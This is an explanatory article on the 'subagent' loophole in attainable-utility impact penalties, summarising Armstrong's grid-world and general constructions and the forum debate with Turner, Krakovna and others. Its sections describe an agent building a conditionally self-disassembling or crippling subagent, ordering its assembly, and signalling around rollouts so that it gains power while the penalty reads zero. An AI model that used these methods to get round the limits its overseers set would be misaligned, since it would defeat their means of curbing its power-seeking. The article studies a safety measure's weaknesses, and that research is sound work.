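# How subagents can get around attainable-utility impact penalties

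## What do auxiliary-goal penalties measure, and why would a second agent matter?

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) is one of several proposed impact penalties, which designers subtract from an artificial agent's reward to discourage it from causing large side effects or gaining power while it works on a task. Alexander Turner, who writes on the forum LessWrong as TurnTrout, proposed AUP in the 2018 post "Towards a New Impact Measure". In early 2020, Stuart Armstrong described a way around it in *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful*. The agent builds a second agent, called a subagent, and lets it do the work. AUP penalizes the first agent for changes in what the first agent itself could do, so the subagent can become very powerful while the first agent incurs little or no penalty.

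### The problem of the incomplete reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns which actions bring it the most reward. Designers specify the task with a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation and action, and they often get it wrong. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) mentions a video-game agent that died on purpose before a level where points were harder to score, and another that volleyed a Pong ball indefinitely because this exploited a learned predictor of reward.

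AUP addresses a more common fault, in which the reward omits something the designers care about. Suppose an agent must carry a box across a room, and a vase stands on the shortest path. A reward for fast delivery gives the vase no value, so the agent gets slightly more reward for walking through it than around it. The designers could add a term for vases, but they would also need terms for the carpet and the cat. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, point out that such lists take a lot of human input and are unlikely to scale to complex environments. A flat ban on irreversible change fails too, because some tasks require it, as making an omelette requires breaking eggs. A penalty can handle both cases if its weight is right. It would outweigh the small gain from walking through the vase but not the large reward for making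 the omelette.

Turner and colleagues treat specifying a reward as a game with many rounds. The designers supply a reward, the agent optimises it, and the designers see what went wrong and supply a better one. This works only if the agent has not meanwhile done damage that a better reward can't undo. A factory robot that drives to the wrong place wastes an afternoon, but if it wrecks expensive equipment, every later round is worse because correcting the reward won't bring the equipment back. The designers do not yet know the correct reward, so they cannot directly tell the agent to preserve its ability to pursue that reward. Turner and colleagues propose preserving the agent's ability to pursue many other rewards, expecting that this will also help preserve its ability to pursue the correct one.

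### The formula

A *state* is the situation at a given turn, and a *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, so a reward of 1 that arrives n turns from now is worth γⁿ today. The *Q-value* Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent can expect for some goal if it takes action a in state s and then follows the best policy for that goal. *Attainable utility* is the general term for such quantities, meaning the reward the agent could expect for a goal if it pursued that goal optimally from now on.

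An agent has an attainable utility for a goal even if it never pursues that goal. For example, a robot that sorts parcels has an attainable utility for painting the walls, and this value can rise or fall while the robot keeps sorting.

For AUP the designers supply a primary reward R0, which describes the task, and a set of auxiliary rewards R1, R2 and so on, which they use only for measuring. They also designate one action as the *noop*, written ∅, in which the agent does nothing. Turner and colleagues then define the penalty for an action as

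Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

where Qᵢ is the Q-value for the auxiliary reward Rᵢ and the sum runs over all the auxiliary rewards. The agent compares how well it could serve each auxiliary goal after the action with how well it could serve it after doing nothing, and adds up the differences.

Suppose a warehouse robot has γ = 0.9 and two auxiliary rewards. One gives a reward of 1, once, when the robot puts a certain vase on its shelf, which takes two moves. The other gives a reward of 1, once, when the robot reaches its charger, three moves away. If the robot does nothing this turn, it could still shelve the vase two turns from now, for a Q-value of 0.9² = 0.81, or reach the charger three turns from now, for a Q-value of 0.9³ = 0.729. If it instead takes a shortcut that brings it one step closer to the charger but smashes the vase, the charger's Q-value rises to 0.81 and the vase's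 drops to 0. The penalty is |0 − 0.81| + |0.81 − 0.729| = 0.891. A careful step towards the charger leaves the vase whole and still two moves from its shelf, so only the charger's Q-value changes and the penalty is 0.081, one eleventh as large.

The raw figure depends on how generously the designers scaled the auxiliary rewards, so Turner and colleagues divide it, in the usual version, by the sum of the noop Q-values (here 0.81 + 0.729 = 1.539). They multiply the result by a weight λ and subtract it from the primary reward:

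R_AUP(s, a) = R0(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

With λ = 0.67, their default, the robot's penalty is about 0.39 for the short cut and about 0.04 for the careful step. They describe λ loosely as the designers' belief about how badly they may have specified the task. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) keeps this structure but replaces the Q-values with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts λ during operation to obtain a statistical guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

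The vertical bars in the formula make the penalty apply to gains in ability as well as losses. Nobody minds if the agent becomes better at the correct goal, but Turner and colleagues justify penalizing gains with the example of shutdown. Suppose the operators will switch the agent off if it does nothing. If it hides in the factory, it stays on and can serve every auxiliary goal better than if it were off. A penalty on losses alone would not penalize hiding. A commenter on Turner's 2018 post objected that a button that ends the agent's run may be a supervisor's signal or a mere obstacle, and that penalizing every gain in ability deters the agent from disabling it in both cases.

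### Why attainable utility stood in for power

Auxiliary goals are linked to power because forms of power such as money, tools and free movement help with almost any aim. In *Appendix*, Armstrong argues that an agent that accumulates power can affect more things and so could achieve more goals. He infers that if an agent that could achieve few goals can suddenly achieve a great many, its power has very probably grown.

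Turner's 2018 post applies the idea to both decreases and increases in an agent's ability to achieve other goals. Making one paperclip uses a little energy and leaves nearly every other goal as attainable as before, whereas turning the planet into paperclips destroys the means of doing anything else. Inventing a powerful, general optimisation algorithm would help an agent with nearly all other goals, so it changes the agent's prospects for them much more than narrowly improving its method for the task at hand. In a later review of the post, TurnTrout explained why increases matter in particular. Unless its goal is outright malicious, an agent seems to have reason to harm people only where the harm makes it more able to achieve its own ends. If becoming more able is heavily penalised, that reason weakens, and the designers don't have to describe human values to get this benefit.

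This depends on the goals being correlated, so that an action that matters for the correct goal also changes how well the agent can achieve the auxiliary ones. Turner and colleagues found some support for this in small simulated worlds, where as few as five randomly generated auxiliary rewards were enough to make the agent behave conservatively. The penalty also depends on the agent's own attainable utility changing in step with its actual influence. Their paper does not test this assumption, and Armstrong's argument challenges it.

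### What to measure, and what to compare it with

Krakovna and colleagues divide an impact penalty into two parts that a designer can choose separately. The *deviation measure* defines what counts as a difference between two states, and the *baseline* is the state that the current one is compared with. In their notation, the agent receives r − β · d(s; s′), where r is the task reward, β the weight of the penalty, s the state after the agent's action, s′ the baseline state and d the deviation measure.

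The obvious baseline, the starting state, fails in any world that changes by itself. Krakovna and colleagues built a toy sushi restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. Once the customer eats it, the starting state can't be restored, so an agent that must stay close to that state has a reason to take the dish away first. Most of the debate over subagents therefore concerns two other baselines, both of which use the noop. Krakovna and colleagues define the noop as an action with the same effect as switching the agent off for that turn.

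The *inaction baseline* is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing from the start. The sushi gets eaten in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But suppose the agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt that would otherwise carry it to destruction. The vase breaks in the baseline world, so the agent is penalized every turn that the real vase stays whole. Once it has collected its reward, its best move is to put the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting.

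The *stepwise inaction baseline* is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing on its latest turn only. The agent is penalized only once for rescuing the vase, when it does so, and gains nothing by undoing the rescue. AUP uses this baseline, since the term Q(s, ∅) starts from the agent's present state, whatever the agent did earlier. Doing nothing on a turn always incurs zero penalty, because the agent is then comparing a state with itself. Armstrong calls this a key fact for his example.

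A one-turn comparison can miss delayed effects. Turner and colleagues give an example with a single auxiliary reward of 1 for every turn the agent remains switched on. The agent will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two turns. The Q-value is 1/(1 − γ) for disabling the switch on the first turn and γ/(1 − γ) for doing nothing, a difference of only 1. The difference is small because the Q-value for doing nothing is calculated as if the agent will pursue the auxiliary goal optimally from the next turn, and so disable the switch then. With γ = 0.996, the setting in their experiments, a comparison with actual shutdown would give a difference of 250. To address this, they compare the Q-values after a *rollout*, which simulates the agent following a fixed policy, such as doing nothing for several turns.

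As for the deviation measure, three candidates recur in the argument.

AUP measures the change in attainable utility. Krakovna and colleagues' version compares states instead of actions. It averages |V(s′) − V(s)| over the auxiliary rewards, where V(s) is the most reward the agent could collect from state s onwards.

Relative reachability (RR), the measure that Krakovna and colleagues introduced, asks how much harder it has become for the agent to get to other states. The reachability of state y from state x is the expected value of γ raised to the number of steps needed, under the policy that gets there best. RR averages the losses over all states:

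d_RR(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ_y max(Reach(s′; y) − Reach(s; y), 0)

Here |S| is the number of states. An earlier kind of penalty depended only on whether the agent could return to the baseline state, so it gave the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. RR gives a larger penalty for breaking a hundred because more states become unreachable.

Twenty billion questions (20BQ) is an older and cruder penalty. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) describes penalising the agent for changes in the expected values of a very large number of variables that describe the world, relative to a world in which the agent was never switched on. Armstrong later conceded that his early measures worked only in narrow circumstances and needed tricks to get anything useful out of the agent.

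The form of RR above counts only losses, while AUP counts both gains and losses, but this difference is incidental. Krakovna and colleagues write both measures as a weighted sum of f(V(s′) − V(s)), where the *value-difference function* f turns a change in value into a penalty. The choice of f determines whether gains count, and a designer can use either choice with either measure. With one auxiliary reward for each state, and under certain conditions, AUP reduces to a form of RR.

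### Whose ability?

The variables in 20BQ can describe the world without reference to who changed it. If a subagent floods the warehouse, the water level changes just as it would if the first agent, A, had opened the tap. Each Q-value in AUP instead measures how much auxiliary reward A could collect if it tried. Such a penalty is *indexical*, meaning that it depends on which agent it refers to. A subagent's abilities therefore affect the penalty only so far as A could make use of them.

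A second agent often makes A better able to achieve the auxiliary goals. If A builds a powerful machine that obeys orders, A can direct it towards any of those goals, so A's Q-values jump and A is penalized. Turner was considering cases like this in 2018 when he wrote that creating a high-impact successor is "basically just as impactful as being that successor agent". This is true of an obedient successor, but it may not be true of one that pursues the primary reward without changing how well A could achieve the auxiliary goals.

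Armstrong posted about the subagent problem as early as 2015, before AUP existed, and readers of Turner's post soon found versions that applied to AUP. One reader imagined an agent that builds a helper, H, which maximises the agent's real goal but would switch to an auxiliary goal if the agent asked. Another proposed a device that delays the agent so that each step of a plan to seize control leaves the agent's attainable utilities exactly as they would be if it had done nothing. The device isn't an agent in any interesting sense, but it also stops the penalty from reflecting what is actually happening.

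Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli submitted *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* on 26 February 2019 and last revised it on 10 June 2020. Armstrong's *Appendix* appeared between those dates and was online by 12 February 2020, when an issue of the Alignment Newsletter linked to it. A reader commented under it that the idea sounded like one of their own comments on Turner's 2018 post, and the reply was "Yep". Armstrong added further posts on 12 and 13 February and presented the whole argument in an illustrated post on 24 February. Turner discussed it in his own post three days later. He had already welcomed the *Appendix* in its comments, where he wrote that an agent can make the formal measurement of its power stop tracking its actual power, and called this "the primary remaining open challenge in impact measurement".

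## How can an agent build a subagent without being penalised?

An agent under AUP can build a subagent without penalty if, at each step, it could pursue every auxiliary goal exactly as well as if it had done nothing that turn. Armstrong's *Appendix* shows this in a small grid world where a robot can suddenly become very powerful. His companion post of 13 February 2020, *In theory*, gives a method that does not depend on the grid.

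### The robot alone in the corridor

The robot, A, lives in a very long corridor. It earns a primary reward R0 of 1 for pressing a distant blue button by moving onto it. Each turn it can move one square in any direction, including diagonally, handle anything in the eight squares around it, or do nothing. There is an alcove every three squares along the top of the corridor. Each alcove contains a glowing square, set back alternately by one square or two. If A reaches a glowing square, it permanently gains the ability to teleport anywhere, which is the increase in power that the designers want to prevent.

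They give A a single auxiliary reward, R, worth Ω if the robot is ever on a red button. No path leads to the red button, so A can only get there by teleporting. If the nearest teleporter is k moves away and A does nothing this turn, its best plan for R takes k moves and then one more turn to teleport. The Q-value for R is therefore

Q(s, ∅) = Ωγ^(k+1)

A reader of *Appendix* asked whether a "+1" in the formula was a typo, and Armstrong rewrote the expression in this form. The exponent is right if the current turn counts as turn 0, as it did for the warehouse robot. A does nothing on turn 0, moves on turns 1 to k, and teleports on turn k + 1.

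A step towards the teleporter leaves k − 1 moves and raises the Q-value to Ωγ^k, so the penalty is Ω(γ^k − γ^(k+1)). A step away lowers the Q-value to Ωγ^(k+2), for a penalty of Ω(γ^(k+1) − γ^(k+2)). A starts two moves from a teleporter. With γ = 0.9, it has these options:

| A's action | Moves left to a teleporter | Q-value for R | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 2 | 0.729Ω | 0 |
| Step to another square at the same distance | 2 | 0.729Ω | 0 |
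| Step towards the teleporter | 1 | 0.81Ω | 0.081Ω |
| Step away from every teleporter | 3 | 0.6561Ω | 0.0729Ω |

If Ω is large, A's best policy is to stay exactly two moves from the nearest teleporter all the way along the corridor. To do this, A keeps away from the wall where the alcove is shallow and moves up to the wall where the alcove is deep. This zigzag takes no longer than a straight path, because a diagonal step takes A as far along the corridor as a straight one.

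Armstrong says only that Ω must be "sufficiently large", but the numbers give an idea of how large. Suppose A goes for the teleporter. It pays 0.081Ω for the first step and 0.09Ω for the second, which comes to 0.162Ω after discounting. Teleporting to the blue button then adds no penalty, since the red button is one turn away whatever A does next. A presses the blue button on turn 2, for a reward of 0.81. With Ω at 5 or more, the penalty wipes out the whole reward and A does better by walking. (Armstrong subtracts the penalty as it stands. If the designers divided it by the noop Q-value, as Turner and colleagues usually do, Ω would cancel and they would have to raise the weight λ instead.)

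So far AUP works as intended, because A reaches the button and never gains the power to teleport. This depends partly on the spacing of the alcoves. If the corridor had teleporters only at its two ends, A would be penalised for every step away from the first one, and with a large Ω it could not set out for the blue button.

### A second robot in the next square

Suppose that A has building materials within reach and builds a subagent, SA, in a square beside it. A has not moved, so it is still two moves from a teleporter. The fastest way to get a robot onto the red button is still for A to walk to the teleporter and use it, as long as SA is no closer to a teleporter than A is. Each building step, including the last, therefore has a Q-value of 0.729Ω, the same as doing nothing, and the penalty is |0.729Ω − 0.729Ω| = 0.

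Once SA is complete, A does nothing for the rest of the run. SA is not penalised for its own abilities, so it walks to the teleporter and teleports onto the blue button. A still receives the reward R0, which is given whenever any robot is on the button, as Armstrong confirmed when a reader asked. He added that if A itself had to be on the button, SA could carry it there after crippling it.

SA needs two moves and one teleport, so A gains from this plan whenever walking would take more than three turns longer than building SA. If building takes 5 turns and walking takes 100, SA presses the button on turn 7, for a discounted reward of 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. If A walked instead, it would press the button on turn 99, for a reward of about 0.00003, so building the subagent is A's best policy.

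If designers try to stop A from doing nothing forever, A could step back and forth between two squares that are both two moves from a teleporter, again at no penalty. SA can also dismantle A, with A's help, if only gains are penalised. If losses count too, SA can first commit to being on the red button two turns after A asks for it. If A does nothing on turn 0 and asks on turn 1, SA arrives on turn 3, which gives A the same 0.729Ω that it could have earned on its own. SA can then dismantle A, so long as A can still ask. A never asks, but its attainable utility stays the same because it could.

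### After the subagent exists

Armstrong's argument depends on the claims that A can build SA with little penalty and that A incurs no penalty after SA exists. A critic could accept one claim and reject the other.

The claim about what happens afterwards holds because the stepwise inaction baseline gives A zero penalty for doing nothing in any state, even one in which SA controls the entire grid. SA's actions may greatly change A's Q-values, but they change both sides of the comparison equally. A commenter on *In theory* asked whether the general problem was that large changes in the noop Q-value escape the penalty. Armstrong replied that such a change does not count by itself.

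Turner and colleagues chose the stepwise baseline partly for this property, and they meant it to leave room for other agents, such as humans, to respond. If A were penalised for everything that people around it did, it would have a reason to stop them. But the formula has no term for whether A built the other agent, so it doesn't penalise A for SA's actions any more than for a passer-by's.

A therefore incurs all of its penalty before SA is running. In a comment on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Armstrong adds that a defender of AUP has to show that the penalty for creating a subagent is larger than the one A would incur without a subagent. In the corridor with teleporters only at its ends, the first three steps away from a teleporter give A penalties of 0.0729Ω, 0.0656Ω and 0.0590Ω, which total about 0.18Ω after discounting. If A fumbled the assembly and incurred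 a penalty of 0.1Ω, that would still be less than the penalty for those three steps, and after those steps A would still have most of the corridor to walk.

### Building a subagent in a single action

The corridor is a convenient world, with one auxiliary reward and a simple shortest route. *In theory* asks what the smallest possible penalty for building a subagent would be in general. To keep this apart from the cost of the individual steps, Armstrong supposes that A can build SA in one action, which can be written *build*. A takes it in state s on turn t. He makes four assumptions:

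1. A can make its policy visible to SA.
2. SA can disassemble itself.
3. SA has some policy, π_SA, that yields no more of any auxiliary reward R than A could have obtained by doing nothing on turn t and then pursuing R as well as possible. In symbols, the expected R under π_SA is at most Q_R(s, ∅).
4. SA must follow a particular program on turn t + 1, and on that turn only.

The program makes SA disassemble itself if A has switched to the best policy for some auxiliary reward R. Otherwise, SA follows π_SA.

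To find the penalty for *build*, take any auxiliary reward R and work out Q_R(s, *build*). By definition, this is the reward A could expect if it built SA and then pursued R optimally from turn t + 1. But SA would see that A had switched to pursuing R, and would take itself apart. A would then be where it would have been had it never built SA, so

Q_R(s, *build*) = Q_R(s, ∅)

Since R could be any of the auxiliary rewards, every term in the penalty is zero, and so is their sum.

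The third assumption closes a gap in this proof. Without it, A's best policy for R might have been to avoid visibly pursuing R, leave SA to run, and collect whatever R it happened to produce, which would have raised the Q-value. The assumption rules this out by requiring that π_SA produce no more R than A could have obtained without a subagent. Armstrong thinks a suitable π_SA very likely exists and that the challenge is to find one that is also good for R0. The assumption limits only how much R the subagent produces, so the subagent can still gain control over R. In the corridor, a subagent that can teleport but never touches the red button produces no R.

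With γ = 0.9, the warehouse robot's Q-values after doing nothing were 0.81 for shelving the vase and 0.729 for reaching the charger. If it builds an obedient helper that could complete either errand on the next turn, both Q-values rise to 0.9, and the penalty is 0.09 + 0.171 = 0.261. If it instead builds a helper with Armstrong's program, the helper would fall to pieces if the robot turned to either errand, leaving the vase two moves from its shelf and the charger three moves away. The Q-values stay at 0.81 and 0.729, so the penalty is zero, even though this helper could be physically identical to the obedient one and equally capable of running the warehouse.

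Self-disassembly is only the simplest way to get this result. In a footnote, Armstrong says that SA just has to help or hinder A by the right amount. He would be surprised if none of SA's possible policies, from the most helpful to the most obstructive, left A exactly as well off as with no subagent. The formula uses a separate hypothetical future for each auxiliary reward, and in each one SA can see which reward A is pursuing and respond to that one alone. With thirty auxiliary rewards, the default number in Turner and colleagues' experiments, SA therefore needs thirty conditional responses rather than a single course of action that balances all thirty rewards at once.

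After building SA, A does nothing. SA sees that A is not pursuing any auxiliary reward and follows π_SA on turn t + 1. From then on, SA has no obligations, because A continues to do nothing and A's penalty stays at zero.

The construction also works against the inaction baseline if its first branch is changed. The present may already differ from the baseline world, so removing itself may not be enough, and SA must bring A's attainable utility for R to the baseline value. Armstrong assumes that SA has one policy that would leave A at or below that value and another that would leave A at or above it, and infers that some policy in between matches it exactly. For example, suppose the baseline value is 0.729Ω, and SA could either cripple A, leaving it with 0, or help it to 0.9Ω. If SA helped with probability 0.81 and crippled A otherwise, A's expected value would be 0.729Ω. SA can easily cripple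 A if A makes itself vulnerable, and SA can probably help A because a second machine usually makes a goal easier to reach.

SA may be unable to match the baseline for some rewards, but it only needs to bring the average penalty below that of any other action open to A. An intelligent subagent can adjust many attainable utilities precisely enough to do this, which few ordinary actions can. Armstrong concludes that building one "would not only be permitted, but would be required", because it would be A's best way of minimising a penalty meant to discourage it from gaining power. Under this baseline, however, SA still faces some restrictions after its first turn.

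### Why the policy comes before the machine

In practice, building a subagent takes many actions, and A faces a penalty check at each one. Armstrong's key requirement is that A must design the policy first and build the subagent around it, rather than build a general-purpose subagent and then load the right policy into it.

A capable machine without a fixed program is a tool that A could use for anything, so building one incurs a penalty. Suppose the warehouse robot has nearly finished a general-purpose helper. The robot could load any program on the next turn, and the helper could carry it to the charger on the turn after that. The charger's Q-value has risen from 0.729 to 0.81, so the robot has incurred a penalty of 0.081 by this point. If it then locks in a program that refuses to help, the Q-value falls back to 0.729 and the robot incurs another 0.081, because the penalty counts losses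 as well as gains. A robot that fixes the program from the start avoids both penalties, because it never has a machine that it could turn to an auxiliary goal.

Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020) gives an order of assembly that meets the requirement. A assembles SA without legs, programs it, and only then attaches the legs. A should program SA as early as possible and make the program hard to change, because a nearly complete SA that can still be reprogrammed might add to A's power. Under the stepwise baseline, the program can be very short: "On your first two turns, do nothing. After that, do what you please."

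This works in the post's simple grid because A's best policy for the auxiliary reward is always to go straight to its target. If SA stands idle for two turns, it can neither block A nor speed it up as it sets off. After those two turns, A has in fact stayed where it was, so SA is free to do as it likes. In less simple worlds, SA would have to help or hinder A by just the right amount while A pursued the auxiliary goal, and would be free only once A was clearly not pursuing it. Turner pointed out in the comments on *Appendix* that the argument enlarges A's set of actions, since A can now make requests of SA and program it with any policy. He accepted this as valid but wanted it stated openly.

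None of this proves that A can always find a penalty-free sequence of steps. *In theory* says the penalty for the steps is the part of the argument with "the most to criticise". Armstrong's argument here is much weaker than the proof for a single action. He expects that a superintelligent agent should manage the trick in most situations, because some worlds allow it and nobody has proved it impossible in the rest.

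### Does the promise bind the subagent?

Flo, who summarised the argument for the Alignment Newsletter, doubted that SA would be so free. In the summary, the powerful subagent commits to balancing out any changes it causes in A's attainable utilities, and Flo was unsure how tightly this would constrain it. A subagent that had to cancel every effect of its growth on A's attainable utilities might not be able to grow much.

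Armstrong replied under *Appendix* that SA has exactly the same goal as A, R0 minus the penalty, and makes no separate commitment to balance anything. Because the penalty still refers to A, SA can gather power for itself and keep the penalty low by acting on A, weakening it directly or strengthening it indirectly as needed. He also corrected the summary's logic, noting that a typical subagent may well change A's attainable utilities, but A needs only one design that doesn't, so the question is whether A is clever enough to find it.

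Flo answered that "commitment" had essentially meant being subject to A's penalty. Weakening A should also incur a large penalty. If A builds a machine that will weaken it, A's attainable utilities drop as soon as the machine is built, and A is penalised then, unless the weakening is reversible.

This is correct for a subagent that will weaken A whatever A does. In the corridor, an SA certain to seize A before A reached the teleporter would cut A's attainable utility from 0.729Ω to 0. The resulting penalty of 0.729Ω is nine times the penalty for stepping towards the teleporter. The single-action construction avoids this penalty by making SA's conduct conditional. Q_R depends only on the best that A could do for R, and SA leaves A no worse off in any future where A pursues R. SA weakens A only if A does nothing, which is what A actually does.

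Armstrong directed Flo to *In theory* on this point and said that SA apparently needs no constraint except on its first action. This is a stronger answer than his earlier one for the stepwise baseline. If A does nothing from then on, SA's inherited penalty is zero whatever SA does, so "R0 minus the penalty" is R0.

Flo also objected that A's attainable utility for a goal might depend mainly on the subagents A could build to pursue it. If a specialist for one auxiliary goal is easier to build than a generalist, and A uses its time and materials on the generalist, it may lose the chance to build any of the specialists. Its attainable utility would then fall for every auxiliary goal, and the high penalty would rule out the generalist. Armstrong answered that one subagent is enough, since it can build any others it needs. Flo replied that the objection did not require A to build more than one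 subagent, only that building many be infeasible or slow.

The assumption that SA can disassemble itself solves this problem if A gets its materials back at once and undamaged. But suppose disassembly delays the warehouse robot by one turn. Its Q-values fall from 0.81 to 0.729 and from 0.729 to 0.6561, so building the helper incurs a penalty of about 0.154. To bring the penalty back to zero, the helper would have to make up the lost turn on whichever errand the robot chose, and then stop helping.

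## Does looking further ahead close the loophole?

Looking further ahead closes part of the loophole. If the penalty compares whole futures instead of single turns, it penalizes A for building a subagent that will later smash a vase. But A can still build one that gains power without affecting the auxiliary rewards.

### What a rollout counts

Suppose a robot puts a vase on a conveyor belt that will break it two turns later. Right after the move the vase is whole, so a one-step comparison shows little difference from doing nothing. When the vase does break, it would have broken even if the robot had done nothing on that turn, so the vase is broken on both sides of the comparison and the robot is never penalized for breaking it.

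Krakovna and colleagues deal with this by replacing the value of a state with a *rollout value*. Write s⁽ᵏ⁾ for the state that follows s after k turns of doing nothing. The rollout value of s for an auxiliary reward is then

RV(s) = (1 − γ) Σₖ γᵏ V(s⁽ᵏ⁾)

where k runs from 0 upwards. This is a weighted average of what the agent could achieve now, after one idle turn, after two, and so on, with less weight on later turns. The penalty is the weighted sum of f(RV(s′) − RV(s)) over the auxiliary rewards, where s is the state after the agent's action, s′ the state after a noop, and f the value-difference function.

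This example uses one auxiliary reward, for shelving the vase, and γ = 0.9. If the robot does nothing, the vase stays two moves from its shelf, and the rollout value is 0.81. If the robot puts the vase on the belt, the vase is three moves from its shelf for two turns, with a value of 0.729 each turn, and then breaks, with a value of 0. The rollout value is then 0.1 × (0.729 + 0.9 × 0.729), or about 0.14. The penalty is 0.081 with a one-step comparison and 0.67 with the rollout comparison.

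Turner and colleagues use a simpler version that compares the two futures at only one later turn. This was enough for their off-switch problem, which AUP failed without rollouts. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that this version misses any effect after the chosen turn. A subagent could avoid the penalty by standing idle until that turn had passed, provided it would also stay out of A's way whenever A pursued an auxiliary goal.

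Averaging over all turns has a weakness of its own, because a gain on one turn can cancel a loss on another. Suppose a subagent raises A's attainable utility by 0.09 on one turn and lowers it by 0.1 on the next. After discounting, the two changes cancel exactly, and the penalty is zero. Armstrong also gives a stricter penalty. It applies f to each turn separately before adding up, so gains and losses on different turns cannot cancel:

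Σᵢ wᵢ Σₖ γᵏ f(Vᵢ(s′⁽ᵏ⁾) − Vᵢ(s⁽ᵏ⁾))

Here i indexes the auxiliary rewards and wᵢ is the weight of reward i. If f is the absolute difference, the same two changes now contribute 0.09 each.

The choice between the two formulas affects how much SA has to know. A rollout value is one number per auxiliary reward, calculated over futures in which A idles for k turns and then switches to some auxiliary reward. SA only has to get that number right. If SA can tell from the start which reward A will switch to, it can begin adjusting at once. If it sees only an idle A, it has to stay ready for every auxiliary reward until A shows which one it is pursuing. Armstrong saw that whether SA can tell depends on how the designers define these hypothetical futures, and he used the stricter formula to avoid the question.

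### Can designers choose rewards that a subagent will trigger?

*Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* claims that under the stepwise inaction baseline, a subagent undermines every impact measure, even 20BQ. Krakovna (Vika on the forum) objected in the comments that Armstrong analysed a baseline without rollouts. Such a baseline does not penalise delayed effects, whether or not a subagent causes them, so she saw little use in studying subagents under it.

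She argued that, with rollouts, A avoids a penalty for building the subagent in the corridor for two reasons that designers can change. As she read the example, the auxiliary reward counts only A's own presence on the red button, and SA never goes there. If the reward counted any robot, and SA at some point pressed the button, the rollout after building SA would include that event and the rollout after doing nothing would not. A would then be penalized on the turn it built SA. In general, A can avoid the penalty only if the subagent achieves none of the auxiliary rewards, which she thought "limits the magnitude of this problem".

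Designers could pick a reward that any subagent is bound to achieve. Krakovna's example is a reward for reaching any state except the one before A created SA. If A does nothing and nothing else changes, the rollout stays in that state. If A builds SA, the rollout reaches a different state, so A incurs a penalty.

Armstrong's first answer was that the designers would have to define subagents in general, which he called a "very tricky unsolved problem" and suspected was unsolvable. Krakovna replied that they only need to recognise the starting state, not tell the other states apart. She seems to be right, since her reward is defined without mentioning subagents.

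Armstrong's other answer was that building SA only needs to carry a lower penalty than other ways of doing the task. He granted that it will never carry a lower penalty than doing nothing forever, but the designers want the agent to do something and will set the weight of the penalty so that it does. Because a subagent can control the auxiliary rewards so finely, he found it plausible that building SA would carry a lower penalty, or earn more primary reward, than any safe course of action.

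We can check this with Krakovna's example. Suppose the reward is 1 for every turn on which the world is not in its starting state, with γ = 0.9. If A does nothing this turn, it can still leave the starting state on its next move, so its attainable utility is 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9. If A builds SA, the world has already changed and A's attainable utility is 10, so the penalty is 1. But a single step along the corridor also takes the world out of its starting state, so A gets the same penalty for moving one square as for building a subagent.

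Krakovna accepted that the comparison with other actions matters, and said she had only wanted to show that creating a subagent does not avoid penalties. Another commenter noted that the argument assumes A gains from building SA. The reply was that A only needs a gain in primary reward minus penalty. Since the penalty exists to hinder A, taking a few turns to neutralise it should usually be worthwhile.

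### Can the subagent tell which future it is in?

Designers could use rollouts that simulate A following any fixed policy, not just the noop. Armstrong writes this policy as π₀. How much freedom SA has depends on whether A actually follows π₀ after building SA.

Suppose A's latest action is still compared with the noop, but in the rollouts A paces back and forth between two squares. A builds SA and then stands still. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Armstrong gives SA a program for this case. While A follows π₀, SA preserves A's ability to pursue the auxiliary reward and otherwise acts freely. If A ever departs from π₀, SA acts without any constraint.

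The penalty for building SA depends on futures in which A paces for some number of turns and then pursues the auxiliary reward. In all of those futures, SA keeps A's attainable utility where it would have been without a subagent, so the penalty is zero. In the actual run, A stands still, so SA can tell on the first turn that it is not in one of the futures the penalty measures. The only restriction left comes from the first term of the rollout, k = 0, which concerns the actual state just after A has built SA. The same restriction applies without rollouts.

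Designers can prevent this by using the noop in both places. The penalty then also covers a signal that frees SA, even if the signal is a harmless action that differs only slightly from the noop. Suppose A signals by spinning on the spot, an example raised by a commenter called Gurkenglas. On that turn, the penalty compares a future in which A spins and then waits with one in which A only waits. SA moves without restriction in the first future but stays within its limits in the second, so all the consequences of freeing SA count against the spin. Armstrong had at first thought that A could still free SA with such a signal, but he agreed with Gurkenglas, corrected the post and credited Gurkenglas in a footnote.

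In the corrected version, A always incurs some penalty for building SA if the rollouts use the noop, because A's simulated behaviour matches its real behaviour. When A builds SA and then does nothing for ever, the rollout that starts after A builds SA matches what will happen, and the other rollout shows what would have happened if A had never built SA and had done nothing. A is therefore penalised all at once for every difference that SA will make to its attainable utilities. If SA is going to smash the warehouse vase five turns after A builds it, the vase's value drops from 0.81 to 0 from then on, and the penalty is 0.81 × 0.9⁵, or about 0.48.

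This amounts to an inaction baseline that starts when A creates SA. The commenters on the post objected to this description because a stepwise baseline resets every turn, even when it uses rollouts. Armstrong answered that the two baselines coincide here because A does nothing from then on. They coincide exactly only if the world is deterministic. Otherwise, two rollouts can differ by chance, and the penalty partly measures how random the world is. Using A's actual policy for the rollouts has the same effect, whatever that policy is. A has slightly more control than under a true inaction baseline because it decides when the comparison begins.

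Krakovna and Armstrong agreed that rollouts with the noop penalise what SA will do but not what it becomes able to do. In the corridor, SA must therefore keep off the red button but may learn to teleport.

### The winding road

A might even prefer the inaction baseline. Krakovna and colleagues had already noticed a problem with using the noop as the default action. If an agent is driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing at any point leads to a crash. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee in the car makes no difference, so the agent would not be penalised for it.

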